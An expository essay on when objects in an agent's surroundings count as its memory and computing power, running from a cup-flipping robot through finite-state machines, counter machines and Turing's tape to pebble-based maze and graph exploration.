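# External memory: when objects around an agent count toward its memory and computing power

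## The question and the terms needed to answer it

An agent with little memory of its own can store information by changing something nearby and looking at it later. For example, suppose an office robot must water a plant exactly once. Its camera cannot tell wet soil from dry, and its controller, the part that picks its actions, has no free memory to record that it has watered the plant. A cup stands beside the plant, and the robot follows a fixed rule: if the cup is upright, water the plant and turn the cup upside down; if the cup is upside down, drive on. The robot therefore waters the plant only once, however often it passes.

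Without the cup, the same controller fails. Every visit looks like the first, so a fixed rule either waters the plant each time or never does. Only which way up the cup stands distinguishes a first visit from a later one, and the robot keeps no internal record of this between visits. People constantly use their surroundings this way. *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (Martin, Mince and colleagues, 2026) mentions a folded page, a string tied around a finger and footprints in the snow.

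This memory could belong to the robot, to the office, or to the two together. It may be the robot's because the robot turned the cup, and the cup's position means nothing without the robot's rule. But the information is stored only in the office, which is a reason to count the memory as the office's.

Part of the puzzle goes away if we separate what the robot can store internally from what the robot and the cup can do together. The robot stores nothing about the plant internally, but with the cup it waters the plant exactly once. People can agree on both points and still disagree about "the agent's capacity", because the phrase can describe either the robot or the pair, and a figure that is right for the robot may be wrong for the pair.

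### The loop between agent and environment

In *Reinforcement Learning*, the standard textbook on agents that learn from reward, Sutton and Barto (2018) call the learner and decision maker the agent and everything outside it the environment. The plant robot learns nothing, so a wider definition is more useful here. An agent is any system that receives observations and chooses actions, and its environment is everything outside it that it can change or observe. The agent receives an observation and acts, the action changes the environment, and the changed environment produces the next observation.

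In *Agents and Environments*, a section of their 2023 textbook on artificial intelligence, David Poole and Alan Mackworth write the agent's half of this loop as two functions, *command* and *remember*. Adding two for the environment gives the whole loop:

$$a_t = \text{command}(s_t, o_t) \qquad s_{t+1} = \text{remember}(s_t, o_t)$$

$$o_t = \text{look}(e_t) \qquad e_{t+1} = \text{change}(e_t, a_t)$$

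At time $t$, $o_t$ is the observation, $a_t$ is the action, the internal state $s_t$ is the condition of the agent's own parts, and $e_t$ is the condition of the environment. The pair $(s_t, e_t)$ describes the combined system, which Poole and Mackworth call a "world" in *Agents Situated in Environments*, a section of an earlier edition.

In the equations, the past can affect an action by two routes. Internal memory is information about the past that passes through $s_t$. External memory is information about the past that the agent can use and that passes through $e_t$, reaching the agent as part of $o_t$. Effective memory is all the information about the past that can influence the agent's next action, by either route.

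Poole and Mackworth reserve the word "memory" for the internal route, so on their usage the robot perceives a cup and does not remember the plant. But they also advise that an agent should remember fairly stable things that it *cannot immediately observe*. By that advice, a robot that can look at the cup has less to remember, so its surroundings already replace some of its internal memory.

The agent boundary is the line an analyst draws between the agent and its environment, and it need not follow the robot's casing. In the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, Sutton and Barto place a robot's motors, linkages and sensors in the environment, on the rule that anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily is outside the agent. The boundary marks the limit of the agent's absolute control, though the agent may know a great deal about what lies beyond it. By this rule the cup is outside,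 because the robot can turn it over but the gripper may slip or someone else may move the cup.

A controller with a single internal state always responds to the same observation with the same action, so it cannot water the plant the first time it sees it and drive on the second time if the two observations are identical. With the cup in place, the robot's earlier action makes the observations differ. The controller waters when it sees the plant and an upright cup, and drives on when it sees the plant and an upside-down cup. If the boundary is drawn around the controller, the cup changes what the controller observes, but the controller still cannot tell identical observations apart.

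*The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) proves that the size of an agent's internal state space sets an upper bound on its capacity, and concludes that there are sequences of inputs and outputs the agent cannot realise. The result concerns what the agent can do with a given stream of inputs. The cup is not a counterexample, because it changes that stream. Nor does the result imply that the robot cannot water a plant exactly once, since that depends on the robot and the cup together.

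### Storage, memory and computational power

Something with $n$ distinguishable conditions can hold up to $\log_2 n$ bits, so the cup, which has two, can hold one bit. If the robot can also point the handle in any of four directions and tell them apart later, the cup has eight conditions and can hold three bits.

Memory is information about the past that can affect an agent's later actions, and plenty of storage holds no such information. Cups on a shelf in a locked cupboard can be arranged in an enormous number of ways, but these arrangements add nothing to the effective memory of a robot that can neither open the door nor see through it. Likewise, a register inside the agent adds nothing to its effective memory if no rule ever reads it.

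How much memory a task takes depends on what the agent must keep from its past. Poole and Mackworth describe a household agent that buys toilet paper when the price drops below 90% of its average over the last 20 days. One controller stores all 20 prices. A simpler controller stores only a running estimate of the average and adjusts it a little with each new price. The simpler controller uses less storage but behaves slightly differently, because its estimate gives more weight to recent prices and only approximates the true average.

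Researchers use the word "memory" so loosely that anyone making a claim about it needs to state what is being measured and in what unit. Within reinforcement learning alone, Martin and colleagues find the word applied to an agent's dependence on its past, the size of its internal state, particular network designs, and any adjustable parameter or writable store. They measure capacity as "the total internal memory available for learning", which is proportional to the number of adjustable parameters. They leave out the replay buffer, a literal record of past experiences on which one of their agents trains, because they treat its size as constant. That is reasonable for comparing agents of one design, but the measure does not cover everything the agent has kept.

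Computational power concerns which tasks a system can carry out given unlimited time. Poole and Mackworth's slides for the same chapter, *Artificial Intelligence 3e, Lecture 2.1* (2023), list limited memory and limited computational capabilities as separate limits on a controller. More memory does not always bring a new kind of computational power. A thousand cups have $2^{1000}$ arrangements, which is more than anyone could use in practice but still finite. If a finite-state agent (one with a fixed, finite number of internal states) has a thousand cups, some larger finite-state agent could do the same work without them.

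Some tasks are impossible for every agent of that kind. The post *Realizability for Finite State Reactive Agents* gives the example of reporting, after each signal, whether the number of signals so far is a perfect square. A controller with an unlimited number of possible states, however, can compute anything that a Turing machine can. A Turing machine, the standard model of general computation, is a finite-state controller that reads and writes an unlimited tape. So saying that objects in the surroundings make an agent "more powerful" can mean either that they add bits, as the plant robot's cup adds one, or that they widen the class of tasks the agent can do.

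### What the cup needs in order to work

An agent can keep a fact in an object only if it can change the object, the change persists until the agent needs it, and the agent can then observe the object. In terms of the loop, different actions must lead to different conditions $e$, that difference must survive the steps in between, and *look* must then return different observations. If the cup is glued to the table, the robot cannot write. If a colleague rights every cup within a minute, the record is gone before the robot's next visit. If the lights are off, the record is intact, but a robot with a camera cannot read it.

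The conditions correspond to encoding, storing and retrieving in the classical account of memory. Martin and colleagues similarly apply that account to marks in space, with an agent writing at a place when it first visits and reading when it returns. In *Tracking Information Flow through the Environment*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2004) use information theory to describe reading and writing. Sensors extract information from the environment, and actuators "imprint" information on it.

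Persistence comes in degrees. Suppose that a cleaner sets upside-down cups upright one time in ten, and that on a given morning it is as likely as not that the robot has already watered the plant. An upside-down cup still shows that the robot has watered the plant, but an upright cup now leaves a one in eleven chance that it has, in which case it will water the plant again. The cup can still be in either of two positions, so its storage is still one bit, but the information it carries about whether the robot has watered the plant falls to about 0.76 bits.

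The robot also has to drive to the cup before it can read it, and a robot that can view only one cup at a time will get much less use out of a thousand cups than the number of possible arrangements suggests. The access cost of a piece of external memory is the time, movement or effort needed to read or write it. Internal memory has access costs too, but for most purposes they are small enough to ignore.

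One finding seems to conflict with the requirement that the agent can change the object. In some of their experiments, Martin and colleagues gave learning agents fixed marks that the agents could see but not alter, and some agents still managed with less internal capacity. They suggest that reading may be more fundamental than writing, at least for learning to navigate. But the marks worked like signposts, giving the agents information without recording what they had done. An agent that must remember its own past actions still needs something it can change.

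### Agents made of the same stuff as their surroundings

So far we have assumed a boundary between the agent and its environment, and many models include one. Arbital's *Cartesian agent-environment boundary* describes a setup in which only sensory information enters the agent and only motor outputs leave it. Nothing in the environment can damage the agent or change how it thinks. The setup no longer fits if a mushroom changes the way the agent reasons, or if the agent drops an anvil on its own head.

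Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, contrast two characters. Alexei plays a video game that he sees through a screen and acts on through a controller, and he is not part of the game. Emmy is an embedded agent, which means she lives in the world she is trying to change. They list four features of her situation: she has no well-defined input and output channels, she is smaller than her environment, she can reason about and improve herself, and she is made of parts similar to those of everything else.

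The similarity between an agent's parts and the objects around it is what matters for the cup. Alexei is on the other side of a screen from the game, so a cup in the game is clearly not part of him. Emmy, or an office robot, has a memory chip, which like the cup is a physical object with distinguishable states that one process sets and another reads. The chip is faster, more reliable and bolted to the chassis, but these are differences of degree, and no law of physics determines the point at which an object becomes part of the agent.

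Lewandowski and colleagues make this precise by building the agent out of the environment. One of their example worlds is Conway's Game of Life, an endless grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its eight neighbours. An agent in such a world consists of a finite set of cells, and the bound on its capacity depends on which cells count as its internal state. Counting the cells that make up a cup raises the bound, even though the grid itself is unchanged. Their construction limits this choice, because a region behaves as an agent facing an environment only if its inputs coincide with the surrounding cells that affect it.

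The difficulty also arises in ordinary settings. Sutton and Barto set it as an exercise about driving, in which the driver's actions could be muscle twitches, movements of the pedals and wheel, the torque of the tyres on the road, or decisions about where to go. They ask whether there is any fundamental reason to prefer one line between agent and environment over another. Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, points out that a step that pre-processes the agent's input can count as part of the agent or of the environment, and that this choice changes the value functions, the standard measures of how much future reward to expect. The field has no agreed definition that would settle the matter. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan complain in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that it lacks a canonical formal model of an agent.

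In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) go further and argue that nearly every agent has many plausible boundaries. They borrow the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, where the stick may count as part of the person or part of the surroundings depending on how the person is using it. Philosophers who defend the "extended mind" would make a similar case for some of the things people think with. Abel and colleagues regard the choice of frame as arbitrary, but suggest that frames might be chosen by how well they predict or explain. They leave open which principles for choosing are defensible. Drawing the plant robot's boundary around the controller alone gives it one internal state for the job, and including the cup gives it two.

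## A finite-state machine with something to write on

The plant robot's cup holds one bit, and a slightly larger controller could work without it. To see whether objects can ever do more than that for an agent, we first need to know what the agent can do without them. Automata theory, the mathematical study of simple machines, answers this exactly for agents with a fixed number of internal states.

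### What a finite-state agent can do alone

*Realizability for Finite State Reactive Agents* is a post on the forum LessWrong by Vardhan, a research fellow in agent foundations. His agent follows the loop described earlier, with fixed *remember* and *command* functions, a finite set $Q$ of internal states, and finitely many possible observations and actions. Computer scientists call such an agent a Mealy machine.

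If we feed the agent a string of observations, it produces a string of actions, so its behaviour is a function $f$ from observation strings to action strings. Vardhan's main theorem (number 3.11 in one version of the post and 3.13 in another) is that a finite-state agent can produce a deterministic $f$ if and only if $f$ is length-preserving, causal and finite-memory.

Length-preserving means one action for every observation. Causal means that no action depends on later observations, so $f(u)$ is always the beginning of $f(uw)$, where $uw$ is the string $u$ followed by the string $w$. An agent would break this second condition if its first action depended on whether the whole string had even or odd length, because the length isn't known until the string ends.

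The finite-memory condition rests on a test. Take two histories, $u$ and $v$, and suppose that the same further observations $w$ follow both. Write $f_u(w)$ for the actions that $f$ requires during $w$ when $u$ came before. The histories are equivalent if no continuation ever separates them:

$$u \sim v \quad\text{exactly when}\quad f_u(w) = f_v(w) \text{ for every } w$$

Two histories $u$ and $v$ are equivalent if every continuation $w$ calls for the same actions after both, and an agent can then forget the difference between them. If some $w$ calls for different actions, the agent must be in different states after $u$ and $v$. A behaviour is finite-memory when all histories, however long, fall into finitely many of these equivalence classes.

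For example, suppose an agent reads 0s and 1s and must output 1 until it has seen two 1s in a row, and 0 from then on. The possible histories fall into three classes: those that contain "11", those that end in 1 but do not contain "11", and all the rest. The smallest machine that can do this has three states, one for each class.

If two histories leave an agent in the same state, it will respond identically to whatever it observes next, so the two histories belong to the same class. An agent with $|Q|$ states can therefore distinguish at most $|Q|$ classes. If there are finitely many classes, we can build an agent with one state per class. Each new observation takes it to the class of the extended history, and its action is the last symbol of $f$ on that history. The number of classes is thus the smallest number of internal states an agent needs to compute $f$.

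The task of reporting perfect squares, mentioned earlier, fails the test. Suppose one history contains $m$ signals and a longer one contains $m + d$. Let the signals continue until the first count reaches a square, $k^2$, large enough that $2k + 1$ exceeds $d$. The second count is then $k^2 + d$, which is not a square because the next square after $k^2$ is $k^2 + 2k + 1$, so the two histories require different reports. This works for any two different counts, so every count is in its own class, and no finite number of states is enough.

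### Counting the world as tape

A reader of the post pointed out that the head of a Turing machine is also a finite automaton. It gets its additional computing power from the tape. So how does starting the head on an empty tape differ from starting a finite-state agent in a world that contains something that works like a tape?

Vardhan first replied that his agent has no external memory it can write to, and that everything in the environment reaches it through its observations. When the reader pressed the point, he granted it. His model fixes the agent's internal memory but assumes nothing about what the environment can store. If the environment records the agent's actions and later shows them back as observations, the two together "can be (arbitrarily) powerful". He kept the theorem for environments where the observations do not depend on the agent's past actions, or which do not preserve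 what the agent writes. (The "arbitrarily" needs an environment that does some computing itself. A tape only keeps what the agent puts on it.)

I think he conceded slightly more than he had to.

 

The theorem is about the function from observations to actions, which has finite memory whatever the outside world is like. This is true even of a Turing machine's head, which always responds the same way when it reads the same symbol in the same internal state. The tape, like the plant robot's cup, doesn't contradict the theorem, because it changes what the controller observes.

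### A robot with a pile of stones

Suppose that red and blue parts pass a robot on a belt, and the robot must signal whenever it has seen equally many of each. Its controller has one bit of internal memory, which holds the colour in the lead. Beside the robot is a pile of stones, and the number of stones is the size of the lead. A sensor distinguishes an empty pile, a single stone, and more than one stone, but it cannot count any further. The robot follows these rules:

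- If the pile is empty, add a stone and set the bit to the colour of the new part.
- If there are stones and the part has the leading colour, add a stone.
- If there are stones and the part has the other colour, remove a stone, and signal if it was the only one.

Here is what happens when the parts arrive in the order red, red, blue, blue, blue, red:

| Part | Sensor reading | Bit before | What the robot does | Stones left |
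|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | none | either | adds a stone, sets the bit to red | 1 |
| red | one | red | adds a stone | 2 |
| blue | more than one | red | removes a stone | 1 |
| blue | one | red | removes the stone and signals | 0 |
| blue | none | red | adds a stone, sets the bit to blue | 1 |
| red | one | blue | removes the stone and signals | 0 |

The robot correctly signals after two parts of each colour and again after three. Its sensor must tell one stone from several because the robot signals in the same step as it removes the last stone. With a cruder sensor, it would have to look at the pile again.

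This behaviour fails Vardhan's test if we treat it as a function from parts to signals. Five blue parts in a row must end in a signal if red leads by five, and must not if red leads by six. Every lead is therefore in its own class, and there are infinitely many possible leads. But the behaviour needs only two states if we treat it as a function from what the robot observes (the colour of the part and the sensor reading) to what it does.

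For leads of up to 1,000, a machine that keeps the same record without the pile needs a state for every possibility from 1,000 more red to 1,000 more blue. That makes 2,001 states, or 11 bits. The robot and the pile together also have 2,001 states. The pile can have from 0 to 1,000 stones, and the robot's bit doubles these 1,001 conditions to 2,002, but the bit makes no difference when the pile is empty, so two of them count as one. The record takes the same amount of memory either way, but with the stones most of that memory is outside the controller.

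A smaller machine is possible if the lead is guaranteed never to exceed 1,000. It has 1,001 states in a circle, moves one step forward for each red part and one step back for each blue part, and signals whenever it returns to the start. A red lead of 400 and a blue lead of 601 put it in the same state, but within the guaranteed range only a tie brings it back to the start. This saves about one bit. If the limit rises to a million, either machine has to be rebuilt, but the robot only needs more stones.

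### What a second pile adds

One pile is still not enough for the perfect squares. If the pile stays tall, the sensor reading never changes, so on a stream of identical signals the controller eventually repeats a cycle of states. If the pile keeps coming down to one stone or none, the robot and pile eventually return to an earlier condition, and everything repeats from there. Either way, the reports settle into a fixed cycle, which a finite-state agent could produce without stones. The gaps between perfect squares keep growing, so no fixed cycle matches them.

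The task becomes easy with two piles. The robot starts with one stone on the left and none on the right, and at each signal it moves a stone from left to right. When a pile runs out, the robot reports a square, adds two stones to the other pile, and starts moving stones the other way. A pile runs out after 1 signal, then after 3 more, then 5, then 7, so the robot reports squares at signals 1, 4, 9 and 16. The controller needs one bit, for the direction, and after a million signals there are only 2,001 stones.

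Marvin Minsky proved in the 1960s that two piles are enough to do anything a Turing machine can do. Computer scientists call such a device a two-counter machine. The marks on the tape to the left of the head can be treated as one binary number and the marks to the right as another, each with the digit nearest the head last. Moving the head then amounts to doubling one number, adding a digit to it, and halving the other. A robot that cannot count can still double a pile by removing stones one at a time and putting two on a spare pile for each. To halve a pile, it removes two stones for each one it puts down, and the digit is 1 if a stone is left over and 0 if not.

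So far this takes three piles, one for each number and a spare. The robot can manage with two by storing three numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$ in one pile of $2^a 3^b 5^c$ stones. Doubling the pile adds 1 to $a$, halving it subtracts 1, and $a$ is zero if the pile does not divide evenly by 2. Multiplying and dividing by 3 and 5 does the same for $b$ and $c$. The second pile is the spare for these operations.

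Imitating a tape with piles takes a great deal of time and a great many stones. If the ten squares to the left of the head all have marks, $a$ is 1,023, and the pile has at least $2^{1023}$ stones, a number with 308 digits. To imitate one move of the head, the robot must shift the entire pile from one place to another many times. The belt must stop meanwhile, because an agent that acts once per part has no spare steps. Two piles and a tape have equal computational power, a measure that ignores how much work access takes, but the piles are impractical.

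### When the surroundings are finite

Minsky's result assumes that the stones never run out, just as a Turing machine's tape never ends. Real surroundings are limited. Take a controller with 10 internal states that moves along a strip of 20 cells, each holding one of two symbols. To describe the combined system completely, we need the controller's state, its position and the contents of every cell:

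$$10 \times 20 \times 2^{20} = 209{,}715{,}200 \text{ configurations}$$

That is about 27.6 bits, compared with 3.3 bits for the controller alone. The cells add 20 bits, and the controller's position adds 4.3, since it can also carry information about what the controller did before. The total is an upper limit because a given controller may never reach most of these configurations.

As with the thousand cups, the number of configurations is finite, so the combined system is a finite-state machine. Without outside input, it must repeat a configuration within 209,715,200 steps and then cycle forever. With input, Vardhan's theorem applies to the controller and strip together, and the pair eventually fails on the perfect squares as the controller alone does, but much later.

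The strip is still useful because it lets the controller's rules fit in a table of 20 entries, one for each combination of state and symbol. A machine that did the same work with internal states alone could need hundreds of millions of entries. The same 20 rules also work on a strip of 40 cells or 4,000. When people say an ordinary computer has the power of a Turing machine, they mean roughly that its rules set no limit on storage, even though its physical storage is finite.

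### Turing's human computer

Turing modeled his machine's tape on a sheet of paper. When he introduced his machines in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (1936), a "computer" was a person who did calculations, and he defended the design by considering what such a person can do. The computer writes symbols on paper divided into squares, like a child's arithmetic book. Turing argues that the paper's two dimensions are not essential, so a single row of squares is enough.

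What the computer does next depends on the symbols he is looking at and on his "state of mind". Turing limits both. A person can take in only so many symbols at once. For example, nobody can tell at a glance whether 9999999999999999 and 999999999999999 are the same number. The number of states of mind is finite too, because if there were infinitely many, some would be so similar that the computer would confuse them. This argument is rather quick, but Turing adds that the restriction matters little, since the computer can avoid complicated states of mind by writing more symbols on the tape, just as the robot can by using the stones.

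Turing then removes the state of mind from the argument. Even if the computer stops after every step, goes away and forgets the work, he can still finish the calculation if he leaves a note each time with instructions for carrying out the next step and writing the next note. Turing calls this note the counterpart of the state of mind. The note and the symbols on the tape together completely determine how far the calculation has got.

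We can do the same to the robot by replacing its internal bit with a card beside the pile, red on one side and blue on the other. The controller now stores nothing between parts, yet the robot, stones and card together still have 2,001 relevant conditions. How much of a task's memory is internal therefore depends partly on design. But the human computer cannot put everything he contributes into the note. He must know how to read and follow it, and keep its instructions in mind while he carries out the step.

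Turing did not call the tape "memory" in 1936. He justified his definitions by the limits of human memory, and Dresner points out in *Turing on Computation, Memory and Behavior* that this would make little sense if the memory were an unlimited tape. Turing's machine remembers earlier symbols by changing its internal condition, and some of the marks on the tape are rough notes to "assist the memory". By 1948 he was describing the same kind of machine as having an infinite memory in the form of a tape. Dresner thinks that building and using real machines during the war contributed to the change. The mathematics is the same under either description, so it cannot settle whether the tape counts as the machine's memory.

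### Wells and the external tape

In his doctoral thesis, *The External Tape Hypothesis*, the psychologist Andrew Wells turns Turing's picture into a theory of the mind, in which the brain is the finite control of a Turing machine and selected parts of the surroundings are its tape. He argues against the view that the whole machine, including the tape, is in the head and that the senses merely write reports on the tape. He developed the theory in a later book, *Rethinking cognitive computation* (2006).

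One of Wells's arguments starts from the networks of idealised neurons that Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described in 1943. Such a network is equivalent to a finite automaton, and it computes like a Turing machine only if it is given a tape. Wells reasons that if the brain is such a network, any claim that people have the power of a Turing machine has to include the environment. The reasoning is sound as far as it goes, but a finite environment gives a person much more storage, not the full power of a Turing machine. Wells answers that any such theory has to assume unlimited memory, and that the assumption is less unrealistic when large parts of the world can serve as storage.

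Other objections concern differences between the world and a tape. A Turing machine has a fixed alphabet, but there seems to be no limit to what can count as a "3". The philosopher Robert Kirk's examples include a pattern of stones in the desert and a vapour trail in the sky. Wells suggests that such things may be combinations of a smaller stock of basic symbols. Objects in the world, unlike marks on a tape, also often change before the agent returns to them. Wells accepts this and replies only that the rival theories have difficulties here too. He has more trouble with planning, because a control that responds only to its current state and the symbol in front of it seems to leave no room for deliberation. One of his replies allows some symbols inside the agent's head, which he admits may weaken the theory.

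Wells also shows that external memory can slow a machine down. He compares two machines that check whether brackets match. One has three states and a tape, and runs back and forth crossing off pairs. The other cannot write and counts the open brackets using its internal states, so it needs 51 states to handle brackets nested 50 deep. Given 50 opening brackets followed by 50 closing ones, the 51-state machine finishes in 100 steps. Wells's formula for the three-state machine, $2(k+1)^2 + 2k$ steps at depth $k$, gives 5,302, most of them spent moving along the tape. (The thesis prints 2,701, which omits the factor of two.) A robot that added a stone for each opening bracket and removed one for each closing bracket would need only 100 steps, because its pile is always within reach.

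Wells illustrates how behaviour depends on both internal state and surroundings with a pedestrian told to go straight on until the first traffic lights and then turn left. He compares this to a Turing machine that moves along its tape until it finds a particular symbol. But the pedestrian did not put the traffic lights there and cannot change them. Michael Rabin and Dana Scott proved in 1959 that a finite-state machine that can move both ways along its input, but cannot write on it, recognises nothing that a one-way machine could not. The pedestrian could compute more if he could leave marks in his surroundings and come back to read them.

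## A robot that marks a maze with pebbles

Computer scientists usually model the marks an agent leaves in its surroundings as pebbles, which are objects that a robot can drop, recognise later and pick up again. Rabin proposed in the 1960s that pebbles could help a finite-state agent explore. Researchers later proved how many pebbles an agent needs to make up for missing internal memory.

### Mazes on a grid

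*Graph Exploration by Automata* (Ilcinkas, 2004) describes the simplest kind of maze as a chessboard with obstacles. The robot knows the compass directions and can tell which neighbouring squares are open. Its task is to visit every open square.

Lothar Budach proved in 1978 that no finite-state agent can explore every maze. For example, a robot that keeps one hand on the outer wall of a large hall returns to its starting point without ever reaching a pillar in the middle. According to *Patrolling Grids with a Bit of Memory* (2023), Kilibarda has shown that any automaton in a rectangular labyrinth reduces to one that keeps its left or right hand on the wall. But the same paper finds that on a grid, an agent with one bit of internal memory is significantly more powerful than an agent with none.

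With pebbles, the robot can solve the problem for mazes of every size. *Tight bounds for undirected graph exploration with pebbles and multiple agents* (Disser, Hackfeld and Klimm, 2018) reviews how many it needs. Shah showed that five pebbles are enough, Blum and Sakoda reduced the number to four, and Manuel Blum and Dexter Kozen reduced it to two in 1978. Hoffmann then proved that one is not enough.

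LaValle's *Algorithms for maze searching* explains Blum and Kozen's strategy for a robot that carries a counter instead of pebbles. The robot finds the southernmost point of each obstacle (the westernmost such point if there are several) and behaves as if a thin wall ran south from there. These imaginary walls connect every obstacle to the outer wall, so the robot can follow all the walls in one closed loop. On the way, it zigzags across the open floor to avoid missing any squares.

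To find those points, the robot needs to know how far north it is of where it started, and whether it has gone round a loop clockwise or anticlockwise. A clockwise loop has four more right turns than left turns, and an anticlockwise loop has four fewer. The robot can tell them apart with only three internal states by storing the remainder when right turns minus left turns is divided by 3, which is 1 for a clockwise loop and 2 for an anticlockwise one. (LaValle's text swaps these two remainders.) The distance north can grow with the maze, so no fixed number of states can hold it. A counter for a maze of a million squares needs about 20 bits, compared with a million bits for a map with one bit per square.

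### Keeping the count on the floor

The robot can keep this count with pebbles instead. Suppose an obstacle of 4 by 4 squares has open floor all round it, so that the squares next to it form a ring of 20. The robot wants to know whether a particular square is as far south as the ring goes. Here is a simple method with three pebbles:

- Pebble A marks the square in question.
- Pebble B holds the count. If B is five squares along the ring from A, the robot's place on its tour is five squares north of A.
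- Pebble C marks that place, so that the robot can find it again after it has moved B.

The robot moves C round the ring one square at a time. Whenever C goes north, the robot walks on to B and moves it one square further from A, and whenever C goes south, the robot moves B one square back. If C has to go south while B is on the same square as A, A is not the southernmost square, so the robot moves A to C's new square and starts again. If C gets all the way round without this happening, no square on the ring is further south than A.

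The ring always has room for the count, because at most half the steps in a closed loop can go north. The same rules and the same number of internal states therefore work for a ring of 20 squares or 20,000. Each step north or south requires an extra lap, so a square ring of 20 squares takes about 200 moves and one of 20,000 takes about 200 million. Blum and Kozen's own solution is cleverer because it needs only two pebbles.

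### Rooms without a compass

The full title of Blum and Kozen's paper is *On the power of the compass (or, why mazes are easier to search than graphs)*. A graph is a set of points, called vertices, joined by edges. We can think of these as rooms joined by corridors. Rooms with the same number of doors look alike. The doors in each room are numbered, but a corridor may start at door 0 of one room and end at door 2 of the next. The robot knows which door it came in by, but it has no compass and doesn't know the overall layout.

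Without pebbles, the robot's internal memory must grow with the logarithm of the number of rooms. Pierre Fraigniaud and co-authors proved that for any robot with $K$ states, there is a maze of at most $K+1$ rooms that it cannot fully explore. A robot that can fully explore every maze of up to 1,024 rooms therefore needs at least 1,024 states, or 10 bits of memory.

Memory of this order is also enough. Aleliunas and co-authors showed in 1979 that a random walk of $n^5 \log n$ steps visits every room with high probability. For 1,024 rooms, the robot could use a step counter of a little over 50 bits to decide when to stop. Omer Reingold later found a deterministic method that also uses a number of bits proportional to $\log n$. Fraigniaud, Ilcinkas and Pelc showed in *Impact of memory size on graph exploration capability* (2007) that a polynomial increase in the number of states, which multiplies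 the number of bits by a constant, lets a robot explore strictly more graphs.

The rooms could also hold the memory. In the rotor-router method, each room has a pointer to one of its doors. The robot leaves by that door and advances the pointer to the next one. *Tree exploration in dual-memory model* (2021) notes that the robot then needs no internal memory, and that a room with $d$ doors needs $\lceil \log_2 d \rceil$ bits. A building with 1,024 rooms of three doors each therefore needs 2,048 bits, whereas a robot using internal memory for the same task needs a number of bits proportional to $\log_2 1{,}024 = 10$. The robot never has to travel to read the building's memory, because the pointer it needs is always in the room it occupies.

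### Making a few pebbles go a long way

A robot with pebbles has far fewer marks and has to decide where to put them. It can use each pebble as a bit, which is 1 if the robot is carrying the pebble and 0 if the pebble is on the floor. Disser and colleagues prove that six internal states and ten pebbles can replace 1,024 internal states in this way. When the robot goes through a door, it must also bring the pebbles on the floor, without mixing them up with the ones it was carrying. It takes the carried pebbles through and puts them down, goes back for the others, then puts those down and picks up the first group again, so it walks each corridor three times.

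This method uses only whether a pebble is on the floor, not where it is. By also using the pebbles' positions, Disser and colleagues reduce the number of pebbles to the order of $\log \log n$. With base-2 logarithms, $\log \log n$ is about 3.3 for 1,024 rooms and 4.3 for a million. The result leaves out a constant factor, which is large in their proof, so these values are not pebble counts. But the growth is very slow, because squaring the number of rooms adds only one to $\log \log n$.

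Disser and colleagues start from Reingold's method, which produces a list of instructions such as "leave by the next door round from the one you came in by". A robot with enough memory can produce a list that takes it through every room. If it has too little memory, it produces a list meant for smaller graphs. They show that even then, the number of different rooms it visits is exponential in its number of bits, unless it runs out of rooms first. If the robot got stuck among fewer rooms, they could add rooms around these to make a graph of the size the list was meant for, and the list would fail there too. They also make the walk end where it began.

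The robot can now treat the rooms on its walk as numbered in the order it first reaches them, so a pebble in room 5 stores the number 5. In the paper's illustration, four pebbles lie along a walk through eight different rooms. Each pebble therefore stores 3 bits, and together they replace a tape of 12 cells.

To read a pebble, the robot goes back to the start of the walk, which another pebble marks, and counts the new rooms it passes until it reaches that pebble. It can't tell by looking whether a room is new, so it drops a spare pebble there and repeats the walk from the start. If it reaches the spare pebble in fewer steps than the first time, it had already been in that room. To change a bit worth 4, it moves a pebble four rooms forward or back. Whenever it moves to the next room in its exploration, it has to lay out the whole arrangement again from there, one pebble at a time.

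With this extra memory the robot can follow a longer walk, on which a few more pebbles can store even more bits. Each stage doubles the memory and uses the same number of extra pebbles. Starting from one bit, four doublings give 16 bits, which is more than the $\log_2 1024 = 10$ bits needed for 1,024 rooms, and a fifth gives enough for a million rooms. In general, reaching $\log n$ bits takes about $\log \log n$ doublings. The total number of steps is polynomial in $n$.

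Disser and colleagues describe the robot as having constant memory, but they count only its internal states. The robot also needs rules for what to do with each pebble, and the number of pebbles grows with the graph. A plain table of these rules would take a number of bits polynomial in $\log n$. Disser and colleagues show how to compress the table to the order of $\log \log n$ bits, which is small but not constant.

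### Stored bits and usable bits

In a graph of 1,024 rooms, the position of one pebble can store 10 bits. In a graph of a million rooms, it can store about 20. This storage grows at the same rate as the internal memory that a robot without pebbles would need. If storage were all that mattered, some fixed number of pebbles should be enough for graphs of every size.

Disser and colleagues prove that no fixed number of pebbles is enough. They first replace each pebble with a two-state robot that follows the main robot when "carried". This team of robots can do at least as much as one robot with pebbles, so if the team cannot explore a graph, neither can the robot with pebbles.

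Suppose a single robot with $s$ states walks through a graph where every room has three doors and every corridor has the same door number at both ends. Every room looks the same to the robot, so within about $3s$ steps it must repeat a combination of internal state and last door. From then on it cycles through the same pattern of doors. Someone who knows the robot's rules can therefore design a section of graph that it never crosses, which Disser and colleagues call a barrier.

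Two robots are harder to stop, because one can wait as a landmark while the other explores. So the designer replaces every corridor with a barrier that neither can cross alone. The pair can then make progress only by staying close together, so neither can stay behind to mark a place. They behave like a single robot with more states, and the designer can build a larger barrier against the pair. The designer can repeat this step against three robots, four, and so on.

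For $k$ robots with $s$ states each, this gives a trap of at most about $s^{2^{5k}}$ rooms. A team that explores every graph of up to $n$ rooms must therefore satisfy, leaving out constants,

$$n \le s^{2^{5k}} \qquad\text{and so}\qquad k \ge \frac{1}{5}\log_2\left(\frac{\log n}{\log s}\right)$$

If $s$ is fixed, the right-hand side grows without limit, at the rate of $\log \log n$. Earlier traps were too large to establish this rate, because their sizes grew as towers of exponents.

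The theorem shows that any fixed number of pebbles eventually fails as graphs grow, even though the pebbles' positions can store more information in larger graphs. The bound doesn't show that one pebble is too few for 1,024 rooms. For two robots with two states each, the formula gives a trap of about $2^{1024}$ rooms.

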